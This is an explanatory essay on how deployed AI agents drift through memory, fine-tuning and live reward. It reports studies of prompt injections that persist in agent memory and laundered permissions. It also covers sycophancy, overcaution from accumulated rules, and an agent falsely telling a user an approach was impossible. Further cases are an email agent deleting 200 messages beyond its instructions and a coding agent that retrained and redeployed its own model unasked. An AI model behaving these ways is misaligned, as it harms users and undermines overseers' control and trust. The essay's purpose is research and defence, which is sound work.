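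The detector's precision would probably be lower in normal use. If 30 percent of the medical probes led to violations, a detector with these scores would also flag about 36 percent of the harmless requests. If only 1 percent of a real practice's requests led to violations, about one alarm in 37 would be correct. A false alarm may do little harm if the system just answers without memory, but answering a third of all requests that way would lose much of the benefit of memory. The researchers tested only the predictions, not how much acting on them lowers the violation rate. They also scored the detector against labels from the same error-prone judge.

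A system could instead filter notes before storing them. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark of personal agents that learn from use, calls for testing such filters on both safety and how much useful personalisation they preserve. A filter would have trouble catching the February note, though, because it was correct and useful when the assistant wrote it.

### Growing agreement with a familiar user

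Ordinary memory also leads to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 people spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history, and measured how often the models failed to indicate any wrongdoing by the user.

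A memory profile distilled from the conversations raised this form of sycophancy by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the raw conversations made it 25 percent more sycophantic. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the user also raised sycophancy, by 15 percent in Llama 4 Scout and 9 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that some of the effect comes from a long context of any kind.

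Jain and colleagues compared models with and without a history but did not track them as the history grew. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that harmless memories change behaviour than that the change gets steadily worse. *PersistBench* (2026) made a similar comparison with 200 test cases and five models. Removing the memories reduced sycophancy substantially, but the models still failed in about 30 percent of cases, so memory adds to a tendency the models already have.

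How a system stores conversations seems to matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) simulated users who expressed misconceptions in conversation, and found that models with memory systems deferred to these errors more than models that read the old conversations did. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, in which software picks out what to remember. This may be because extraction keeps the user's belief and drops the assistant's objection, much as the summary of the severance emails dropped their limits.

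### When caution builds up

Accumulated memories can also make an agent too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers who use one of the company's newest models, lists "caution that builds up" among the behaviours to watch for, where agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. One of the guide's remedies is to remove lines from the notes and rules that agents carry.

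This could happen to the office assistant. In March it sends a client the wrong price, and the office manager tells it to check with her before quoting prices, but it writes down "check before sending anything to clients". In April a similar mistake produces another rule. By June it asks permission to confirm a delivery date. The file contains only reasons to hesitate, because nobody writes a note when a routine email goes well.

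The same thing happens to the rules that people write for agents. Alexandria (2026), in *Our AI agents' rulebook keeps growing*, describes how Wyrework, a company that runs its own agents, added a new instruction after each mistake and removed almost none. Few of the rules came with a written reason, so deleting one felt risky. Alexandria cites a study of open-source projects in which such instruction files more than tripled in size over their life, and people were less likely to delete older instructions.

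Much of this material may be unnecessary. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But coding evaluations are a poor test of caution, because a rule against deleting a customer's data may matter once a year and make no difference to any coding score.

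A capable model can also hide the need for a clean-up. In *I Found 85 Problems in My Agent*, Jozefiak (2026) describes outdated notes and rules that had built up over ten months in a personal agent's files. The agent performed better than ever after a switch to a stronger model, because the new model worked around the outdated instructions. Jozefiak found the problems only by going through the files line by line and having the agent check each claim against the live system.

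Nobody has measured the growth of caution as carefully as Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured violations, though their method would suit it. A researcher could give the same routine tasks to an agent with successive snapshots of its memory and count the needless requests for approval. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes advice on memory that addresses both kinds of drift. It tells developers to have agents record approaches that worked as well as corrections, note why each mattered, and update an existing note instead of adding a duplicate. If the February note had mentioned the deputy's illness, the assistant or anyone reading its files could have seen that the exception ended when she came back to work.

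## Instructions, goals and conclusions that outlast a session

Suppose the exception about second signatures had come from the supplier instead of the finance manager. In February, the supplier emails an invoice and writes that its bills no longer need a second signature. If the office assistant read this while preparing the payment, it would probably not obey. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results than to instructions from the people they work for. Security researchers call an instruction that reaches an agent through such material an indirect prompt injection.

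This caution depends on what the model can see. In February it can see that the line came from an outside email, and the wording may look odd. But if the assistant saves the line, in June it reads "no second signature needed for this supplier" among its own records, in its own style, without the email. The model may be just as cautious about outside instructions as before, but it can't tell that this is one.

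### How a note loses its source

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or rule, and in the other, the same claim came from a source that could not settle the matter, such as a third party's report. Seven models then each wrote memories using seven designs, most adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of the unauthorised claims became notes that seemed to have the user's authority, and the remaining combination stored none of those claims.

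On average, the models left out 74.0 percent of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2 percent with their limits intact and stored 17.8 percent without them. More than two thirds of the stored claims had lost the information that should have limited their use.

The researchers also gave agents notes that did not state their source, and a task that depended on them. The agents took the action in 50.3 percent of cases where the original source did not permit it and 49.4 percent of cases where it did, so they evidently could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the note lowered the rate of unpermitted actions only to 40.5 percent. A separate label stating what the note could authorise lowered it to 5.8 percent, and the agents completed slightly more of the permitted tasks than before.

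Memory software can also drop the uncertainty from what it records. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that two commercial products turned a remark that someone had mentioned Alice's promotion into a flat statement that she had administrator access. Kwon then gave differently worded notes to an agent that controlled access to a system. When the note stated Alice's access as a fact, all five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. When it began "rumor has it", four of the five granted none.

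Kwon's conclusion that agents respond to confident phrasing and ignore the source is slightly too strong, because attributing the claim to a user cut one model's rate from 81 to 47 percent. But the wording clearly mattered more than the source in this test. Deception was also unnecessary. When Alice really had been an administrator and lost her access in a session the agent never saw, the agent still granted 11 or 12 of 16 requests, depending on the product.

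Signs of an attack can disappear in the same way. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarising can remove the wording that marks an instruction as suspicious while keeping its effect. Advice from a web page can then later look like the user's own way of working.

### Instructions from outside

An instruction planted in one session can do harm in a later one only if the agent saves it and then acts on it. If s is the share of planted instructions that the agent saves, and a is the share of saved instructions that it acts on, then

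share that take effect = s · a

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, measured both factors with 288 cases, grouped by who would be harmed: the user, the project's owner, or someone outside the project. In the first session, the agent encountered an unauthorised instruction, and the researchers checked whether it entered memory. They then removed the original material and started a new session with an ordinary task that did not mention the instruction. In one case, the task was to summarise an expense report, and the stored instruction changed the name of the company to be reimbursed.

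The researchers tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. The four combinations saved 75 to 92 percent of the instructions hidden in outside content and acted on 59 to 76 percent of those they saved. Multiplying the two rates for each combination gives an overall rate of 49 to 63 percent. The save rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the agent got a second prompt if it had saved nothing.

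The failures were hard to notice, which makes the result more worrying. In 55.71 percent of cases with a saved instruction, the agent followed it, completed the user's task and showed nothing unusual in its recorded steps. A manager who checked only whether the expense summary was complete would have approved it. The effect also faded slowly. In a smaller experiment with Claude Code, four unrelated sessions lowered the rate at which GPT-5 followed saved instructions from 70 to 60 percent.

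Shortening the memory does not reliably stop deliberate attacks, although a short memory was the safest design when the agent's notes were harmless. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Zombie Agents* that planted instructions took effect about 77 percent of the time when agents kept their raw history. Designs that condensed the history into lessons cut this to between about 3 and 15 percent, but an attacker who can try many times could still succeed. Dropping the oldest material removed ordinary planted instructions, but those designed to persist remained in memory through more than 20 further rounds.

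Tracking where each memory came from works better. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six current models as assistants in a simulated back office for 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model, such as a false bank account for a supplier. In the first condition, memories carried no source. In the second, the model saw each memory's source and whether it was trusted. In the third, the software also stopped untrusted memories from triggering a payment or data transfer unless the user confirmed it. The table gives the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

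| Model | No source shown | Source shown | Source enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column shows what happened when the models could see each memory's source. When only untrusted memories were available for a payment or transfer, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku never used them in 566 cases, while Llama used them in 347 of 349. Showing the source was enough to restore the first three models' caution, which suggests that they could already be cautious but that the memory system had not shown them the information they needed. Motwani thinks the companies' training against prompt injection plausibly explains this caution, but did not test it. Enforcement by software is still useful because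 a firm cannot assume that its own model will behave this way, and an update could change the behaviour.

With enforcement on and no attacker present, every model completed 86 percent of requests without involving the user, down from between 89 and 100 percent. Each legitimate fact from outside required one question or confirmation, after which the software stored it as the user's own statement. With the careful models, showing the source without enforcement was more annoying than enforcement, because the software merged the user's answer with older untrusted notes on the same subject, the merged note became untrusted, and the model asked again.

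Recording sources also makes it possible to remove saved items from memory when the documents they came from are withdrawn. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew all the documents that contained planted items. None of the saved items stayed in memory when their sources had been recorded. Without recorded sources, between 67 and 93 percent stayed, because nothing connected the agents' notes to the documents.

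The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defences, so the rates in the first two columns are lower bounds. The rates also depend on the setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6 percent of the planted items here, but it retained 60 percent when Wang and colleagues put instructions in the text of shopping pages.

### Permissions and goals that the agent writes itself

Agents can also give themselves permissions by mistake. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who may spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer. A later message narrows the permission to lunches. Then a purchasing record, which cannot change the permission, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". An agent copies this wider category into its notes, and another agent later orders $6,000 of refreshments.

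The researchers tested seven models as note-keepers in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, and two other models acted on the notes. When the note-keepers saw the whole history at once, the acting models carried out only about 1 percent of unauthorised requests. When the note-keepers updated their notes step by step, seeing only the previous notes and the newest messages, the rate rose to 15 percent for free-text notes and 28 percent for structured records. An office assistant that adds to its notes each day also updates them step by step.

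Here s, the share of unauthorised requests for which the structured notes contain a false permission, reached 45.4 percent in the worst case, and a was 99.0 percent. The researchers had chosen acting models that made no authorisation errors when the notes were correct, so almost all of the failure came from the writing of the notes. Stateless training does little to correct that, because the agent receives its score before any later session acts on the note.

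Rebuilding the notes from the full history every three updates reduced unauthorised actions to an average of 4.3 percent, but the result depended heavily on timing. In one procurement test, the rate was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

A note can also omit a restriction. Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which an email agent was told to ask before acting. Software that shortened the agent's context dropped this instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review.

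All these notes misstate what somebody else wanted, but an agent could also write down a goal of its own. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make one session misaligned. A later, ordinary session sometimes carried out the goal that the first session had stored, but this never happened when the first session had a neutral prompt. Since the researchers supplied the misalignment, the result doesn't show how an agent might come to have such a goal in normal use.

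### Conclusions from reflection

An agent might arrive at a new goal by thinking about the goals it already has. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation and defines it in *Value systematization* as a process in which an agent learns to see its earlier values as special cases of "simpler and more broadly-scoped values". A person might begin with ordinary rules about honesty and kindness, decide that they all serve to reduce suffering, and become a utilitarian. This can widen the person's concern to include animals, but it can also seem to justify terrible acts that the original rules forbade.

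Applied to an agent with memory, the argument runs as follows:

1. During long tasks, the agent meets situations in which its aims conflict or its instructions run out, and it reasons about what the aims are for.
2. It finds a general principle that accounts for most of them.
3. It saves the principle, because working it out again would waste time.
4. Later sessions read the principle as settled and interpret new instructions in its light.
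5. Eventually the principle and the original aims call for different actions, and the agent follows the principle.

Without memory, the process stops at step 2 because the conclusion disappears when the session ends. If the office assistant has memory, it might decide that checking invoices, chasing late payments and asking before it spends more than €200 all serve to protect the firm's money. That describes its job reasonably well, but it makes the spending limit look like a means to an end, so the assistant may see no reason to ask about a €210 order that would save the firm €50. The CoinRun agent had two possible goals that training did not distinguish, whereas the assistant would create the second goal itself after training had ended.

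Values can also stay the same while their application changes. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Seth Herd gives the example of an agent concluding that some AI systems count as people. It would still value being helpful, harmless and honest to people, but would act very differently. Herd thinks that reflection could make an agent's values more coherent over time, and that this could help or harm alignment. He thinks the end point is hard to predict and may depend on the order in which the agent reaches its conclusions.

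Step 1 is open to doubt. An agent can think hard about how to empty an inbox without asking whether anyone should want it empty. It can also settle a conflict between two aims case by case, as people usually do, without looking for a principle that covers both. The best reply is that planning already involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent is used to questioning goals. It is unknown whether it would also question its most basic aims.

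Strong character training might also stop the process at step 4. If the agent's memory is text, its weights do not change, so a model with the same trained character reads the stored principle in every session and can reject it. The experiments on permissions give some reason for concern, since agents accepted nearly every false permission in their notes. But agents are supposed to take permissions from their notes, and a well-trained model might be much more likely to reject a note that revised a basic aim. Experiments on false permissions cannot show whether it would.

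People reading the notes might also notice the change, but the assistant has several hundred notes, and one about protecting the firm's money would look harmless. The reasoning behind it may also be missing. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding agent that had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After software replaced its history with a summary, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from the same point with the full history, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. When they shortened the history, a method that kept the agent's own visible words preserved the plan about twice as often as the standard summary did.

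That result makes it less likely that people could follow an agent's reasoning by reading its notes. It also weakens the argument for value systematisation, which depends on conclusions surviving from session to session well enough for the agent to build on them. A principle that the agent loses or distorts every few weeks would be less likely to reshape its other aims, although a distorted principle could itself cause harm.

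Experiments support step 4 for facts, permissions and planted instructions, which agents treat as settled in later sessions. There is only anecdotal evidence of an agent in ordinary use forming a broad new aim through its own reflection and then acting on it. Herd mentions chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and long conversations between models that drifted into radical statements. He notes that researchers could study the question with existing memory systems in simple text-based worlds.

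Researchers could test for value systematisation by adapting Brown and Young's work on maze agents, whose choices they could largely predict from a single score per object. If it happens, an agent's choices between conflicting aims should become easier to predict from a few general values as its stored reflections accumulate. A second agent with equally long notes about routine work would show whether memory of any kind has the same effect.

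## How later weight updates wear away earlier alignment training

A weight update can change an agent's trained character, and the agent may then follow a bad note it would once have rejected. Many updates are fine-tuning runs, in which a developer or customer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some updates do damage by rewarding bad behaviour, but fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken what a model learned in alignment training.

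### What the new loss leaves out

Suppose the office assistant's firm fine-tunes its model on N past invoices, each pairing a document xᵢ with the correct booking yᵢ. The plain loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

It is low when the model gives the correct bookings a high probability. Each training step changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

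Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change with each weight. Many of the same weights also help the model refuse dangerous requests and report honestly. If L_safe is a loss that measures how badly the model does those things, one step changes it by roughly

ΔL_safe ≈ −η · (∇L_safe · ∇L)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning about invoices also improves the older behaviour. When they conflict, L_safe rises, and nothing corrects the rise because the training software never calculates L_safe. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones.

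One remedy adds a penalty for leaving the earlier policy, π_old, which is the model's way of answering before the update:

L(θ) + β · average over prompts x of KL(π_old(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x))

The first term still trains the model on the invoices. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when each answer has the same probability under the old and new models, and grows as those probabilities differ. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. If the old model refused to backdate a fire-safety certificate 99 percent of the time and the new one refuses 60 percent of the time, the divergence on that prompt is about 0.46. The penalty there is therefore 0.46β, while the plain loss is the same as before. But the penalty covers only the prompts on which the software computes it, so if those are all invoices, it doesn't include the change on the certificate request.

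### What harmless data does to refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training a model on ordinary data could make it more willing to answer harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). They named forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, training each version for 200 steps on one of five harmless datasets. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

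Compliance with harmful requests depended heavily on the kind of training data. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of these requests. It complied with 34 to 59 percent after training on general or coding instructions, but with at most 1.4 percent after training on maths problems or medical questions. Even with the same model and data, runs with different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a reassuring test result from one run is weak evidence about the next.

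Cao and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find out what the models had lost. They trained it on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 percent in the others.

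"Forgetting" is therefore a somewhat misleading name, because the models still carried the information that a request was harmful but refused less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues similarly that fine-tuning disrupts a route near the output that turns recognition of harm into refusal. The paper offers this as an explanation for why alignment is easy to damage and to recover. The mechanism remains uncertain because a probe can show what information is present but not what the model uses.

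The finding about maths problems is also not fully settled. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same Llama model on the same collection of maths problems did substantial damage, though less than fine-tuning on openly harmful data.

### Replaying old refusals

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service have a practical reason to prevent this damage, because they host the resulting models. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied a provider that controls the training but not the data that customers upload. They first aligned a model with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned it on one of three customer tasks: solving maths problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code.

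The researchers compared plain fine-tuning with methods from three families. Regularisation penalises change, replay reuses stored examples from earlier training, and model merging combines the weights of separately trained models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that LLaMA2-7B answered unsafely after training on harmless customer data.

| Method | How it protects earlier training | Maths | Reviews | Code |
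|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| LwF | Keeps internal activity on customer data close to the old model's | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of a step that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays stored refusals, with a small unlearning step first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
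| DER | Replays stored prompts with the old model's scores | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MagMax | Merges weights after training | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

Alssum and colleagues judged DER (Dark Experience Replay) the best on balance. Before fine-tuning, the provider stores some harmful prompts together with the aligned model's logits z, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Training then minimises

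L_DER = L_task + λ · average over stored prompts of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

where f_θ(x) stands for the current model's logits. The first term teaches the customer's task. The second grows whenever the model's scores on a stored prompt move away from the old ones, and λ sets the balance. The scores hold more information than the text of a refusal, since they also record how close the model came to answering differently.

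EWC, by contrast, penalises movement in the weights themselves:

Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

where Fᵢ estimates how important weight i was for the earlier training. This is an indirect way to protect behaviour, which may be why it did so badly on maths. DER compares the model's responses with the old ones directly.

In a harder test, 10 percent of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. Plain fine-tuning then led to unsafe answers in 76.7 percent of cases for maths, 78.3 percent for reviews and 86.9 percent for code. DER cut these rates to 2.3, 5.9 and 1.7 percent. When the harmful share of the maths data rose to 30 percent, the unsafe rate rose to 59.9 percent with LwF but only to 4.8 percent with DER. DER also lowered the rate on the maths task in two other models, from 83.7 to 7.1 percent in Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 percent in Gemma-2B.

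DER has drawbacks. With harmless data, models trained with DER solved 22.0 percent of maths problems, compared with 24.8 percent after plain fine-tuning. With poisoned data, they refused 9 to 16 percent of safe prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with about 1 percent after plain fine-tuning. A provider also has to keep the old examples, and Chen and colleagues note that storing raw data can raise privacy concerns.

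The 66 percent for maths looks hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' results. The amount of training may explain part of the gap, because Alssum and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems three times, for 3,000 steps instead of 200. They also aligned their own model from a base version, and its refusals may have been easier to undo than those of a commercial chat model.

A more serious reservation is that the stored examples and the test questions were both mostly direct requests for something harmful. Anthropic's work on blackmail showed that a low failure rate can mean little when training resembles the test. Replay protects the behaviors the provider thought to store, so a buffer of refusals might do nothing to preserve the office assistant's habit of reporting that two accounts do not match.

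### Choosing examples and restricting changes

A provider can also leave out the examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the size of the gradient that each training example produces,

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖

A large Gᵢ often means the model's own answer is far from the target, as when a model that tends to explain itself has to learn one-word answers. The researchers think such examples push the model back towards its behaviour before alignment. Their method, which needs no stored safety examples, first discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then trains on the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

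Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the rate of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B was 36.7 percent with plain fine-tuning and 10.2 percent when their method selected the training examples. Choosing the same number of examples at random gave 31.1 percent, so training on less data explains little of the improvement. A KL penalty for diverging from the aligned model only lowered the rate to 33.5 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method lowered the rate from 44.2 to 18.3 percent, which is still high. The method also required 51 percent more computation.

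The proposed explanation has weaker support than the method. The gradients of high-Gᵢ examples pointed only slightly more towards the pre-alignment weights than other gradients did. Cao and colleagues also found little damage from training on medical exam questions, even though these are the kind of short-answer task that Bach and colleagues consider risky.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, kept the customer's data and restricted the update itself. Inside a model, a layer multiplies its input h by weights W and passes the result through a function f. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the layer's output changes by approximately

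Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

where the zeros mark the values before fine-tuning and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. Holding only one of the two changes near zero leaves the other free to alter the output. Their method, CWAC, therefore restricts both. It strips from each weight update the part that would alter the layer's output on a set of harmful prompts. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into separate features, to find those connected with refusal, and penalises changes in them.

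Across three tasks, CWAC lowered the average share of harmful responses from 52.45 to 10.81 percent in Llama-2-7B, while average accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 85 percent. In Mistral-7B the share fell from 64.45 to 24.22 percent. Combining the two restrictions helps but is less essential than the derivation suggests, because each alone also beat most rival methods and, for a fixed prompt, a layer's input can change only if weights in earlier layers change. CWAC requires full access to a model's weights and internal activity, and like DER it protects behaviour on the kinds of harmful prompt that its designers collected.

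### When an agent does the fine-tuning

All these remedies assume that whoever runs the training knows alignment needs protecting. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes experiments in which an AI coding agent itself decided to train a model. A single model, running on an organisation's own computers, powered both the agent and an application the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain requests into an invented query language, but at first it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly.

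The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Since the agent ran on the same model, it had also changed the weights of every future instance of itself. Irregular showed that such updates could remove a refusal the model had learned. They could also leave confidential details in the weights, which the new version could repeat even when it could no longer read the original files. Both changes reached every service that used the model.

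The agent could do this because the set-up gave it access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version. Agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when the application's own code offered a clear fix, and even capable agents did not reliably complete the whole update. Still, retraining is a normal way to improve a model, so an agent could reasonably read "fix the system" as permission to do it. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all and how people evaluate and approve the result.

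### Larger models, other properties and longer sequences

Researchers have mostly tried the remedies on models with 2 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Cao and colleagues offer some evidence on size, though not on remedies. After training on instructions, Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.1 percent to between 23 and 34 percent, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.1 percent to between 13 and 22 percent. The larger model's compliance rose less, but one family of models is not enough to establish a trend, and 32 billion weights is still modest.

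Refusal also measures only one of the office assistant's alignment properties, avoiding harm, and only when somebody asks for the harm openly. Bach and colleagues included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.2 percent on it after plain fine-tuning and 42.5 percent with their selection. But a model could do well on TruthfulQA and still hide its own mistakes from the office manager. None of these fine-tuning experiments tested whether a model still stops when a person tells it to.

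The experiments also cover only short sequences of updates. The code-suggestion system Cursor Tab can go through four updates in a working day, as many as in Bach and colleagues' whole experiment. Suppose each update raised harmful compliance by half a percentage point. In a test with 288 harmful requests, like Cao and colleagues', that would mean one or two extra answers, too few to distinguish from chance. If the increases added up and updates continued around the clock, 100 updates would raise compliance by 50 points in about a week. Nobody has shown that damage accumulates so steadily, and it may level off. But a developer who compares each version only with the one before could miss it, and a penalty that treats the latest version as π_old would permit the same slow drift. Comparing every version with the original aligned model would avoid both problems, provided that the developer still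 wants the original behaviour.

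## What an agent learns when deployment supplies the reward

An update can make an agent worse by teaching it something new, even if it leaves the agent's earlier training intact. Suppose the firm scores the office assistant on how many invoices it clears each day, and software uses the scores to update it. An invoice that doesn't match its order can take an hour of emails to sort out, while paying it takes a second. The assistant scores higher on days when it ignores mismatches, so the updates can teach it to ignore them even though nobody told it to.

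The assistant is in a loop:

1. Act. The agent answers a question or carries out a task.
2. Receive a score. A user clicks, approves, complains or gives a rating, or a program measures the result.
3. Update. Training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, or the agent saves a strategy that scored well.
4. Act again. The agent starts its next task with the new weights or strategies, and the new scores feed the next update.

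Training before release uses the same loop, but the developer chooses the tasks and the scores. The developer can remove an environment that rewards cheating and add others that reward honesty. After release, customers choose the tasks, and the score is often whatever the business already measures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists this limited control over data as one difference between self-improving agents and ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer can at least add safety examples.

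### How a small advantage grows

Take an invented example. An assistant flatters the user in 5 percent of its replies, and users rate those replies a little higher, so flattery earns 0.07 more reward than accuracy. Suppose that each update multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.07, or about 1.07. If p is the share of flattering replies after n updates, then

p / (1 − p) = (0.05 / 0.95) · e^(0.07n)

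The share reaches about 10 percent after 10 updates, 30 percent after 30 and 64 percent after 50. The first update adds a third of a percentage point, but when the share is near 50 percent, each update adds almost two points.

A penalty for leaving the original model puts a ceiling on this growth. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_original(· | x))

where β is again the weight of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem, in which each reply's original probability grows or shrinks according to its reward r:

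π(y | x) ∝ π_original(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

In the invented example, the odds of flattery therefore rise by a factor of e^(0.07/β) and then stop rising. The share of flattery settles at about 7 percent with β = 0.2, 18 percent with β = 0.05, and 64 percent with β = 0.02. If the developer then makes the version that settled at 18 percent the new reference, the share climbs to 46 percent, and doing this again raises it to 78 percent.

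The penalty measures only distance, so it holds back useful lessons as much as harmful ones. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting just enough from the reward for agreeing answers to keep agreement with users' false beliefs from increasing. In the example, this means taking 0.07 off the reward for every flattering reply, which requires a way to recognise flattery. Their analysis also shows that a reward can favour accuracy on average and still increase flattery under strong optimisation, if a few flattering replies earn extremely high scores. A model that almost never flatters is better protected, because the change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments.

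### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

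The standard evaluations looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial was a weak safeguard because such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly measure the same approval that the new signal rewarded.

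The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

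This was a single batch update, not live learning from each rating. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the damage came from the thumbs signal. But the company had days to test the model before release and could return to an intact older version. A system that updates itself every few hours would have gone through about ten versions in the two days OpenAI spent watching this one.

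### Products that learn from live use

Cursor, the company behind the code-suggestion system Tab, already works at that speed. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs its evaluation suites. It releases the new version if it finds no significant regression, and the cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

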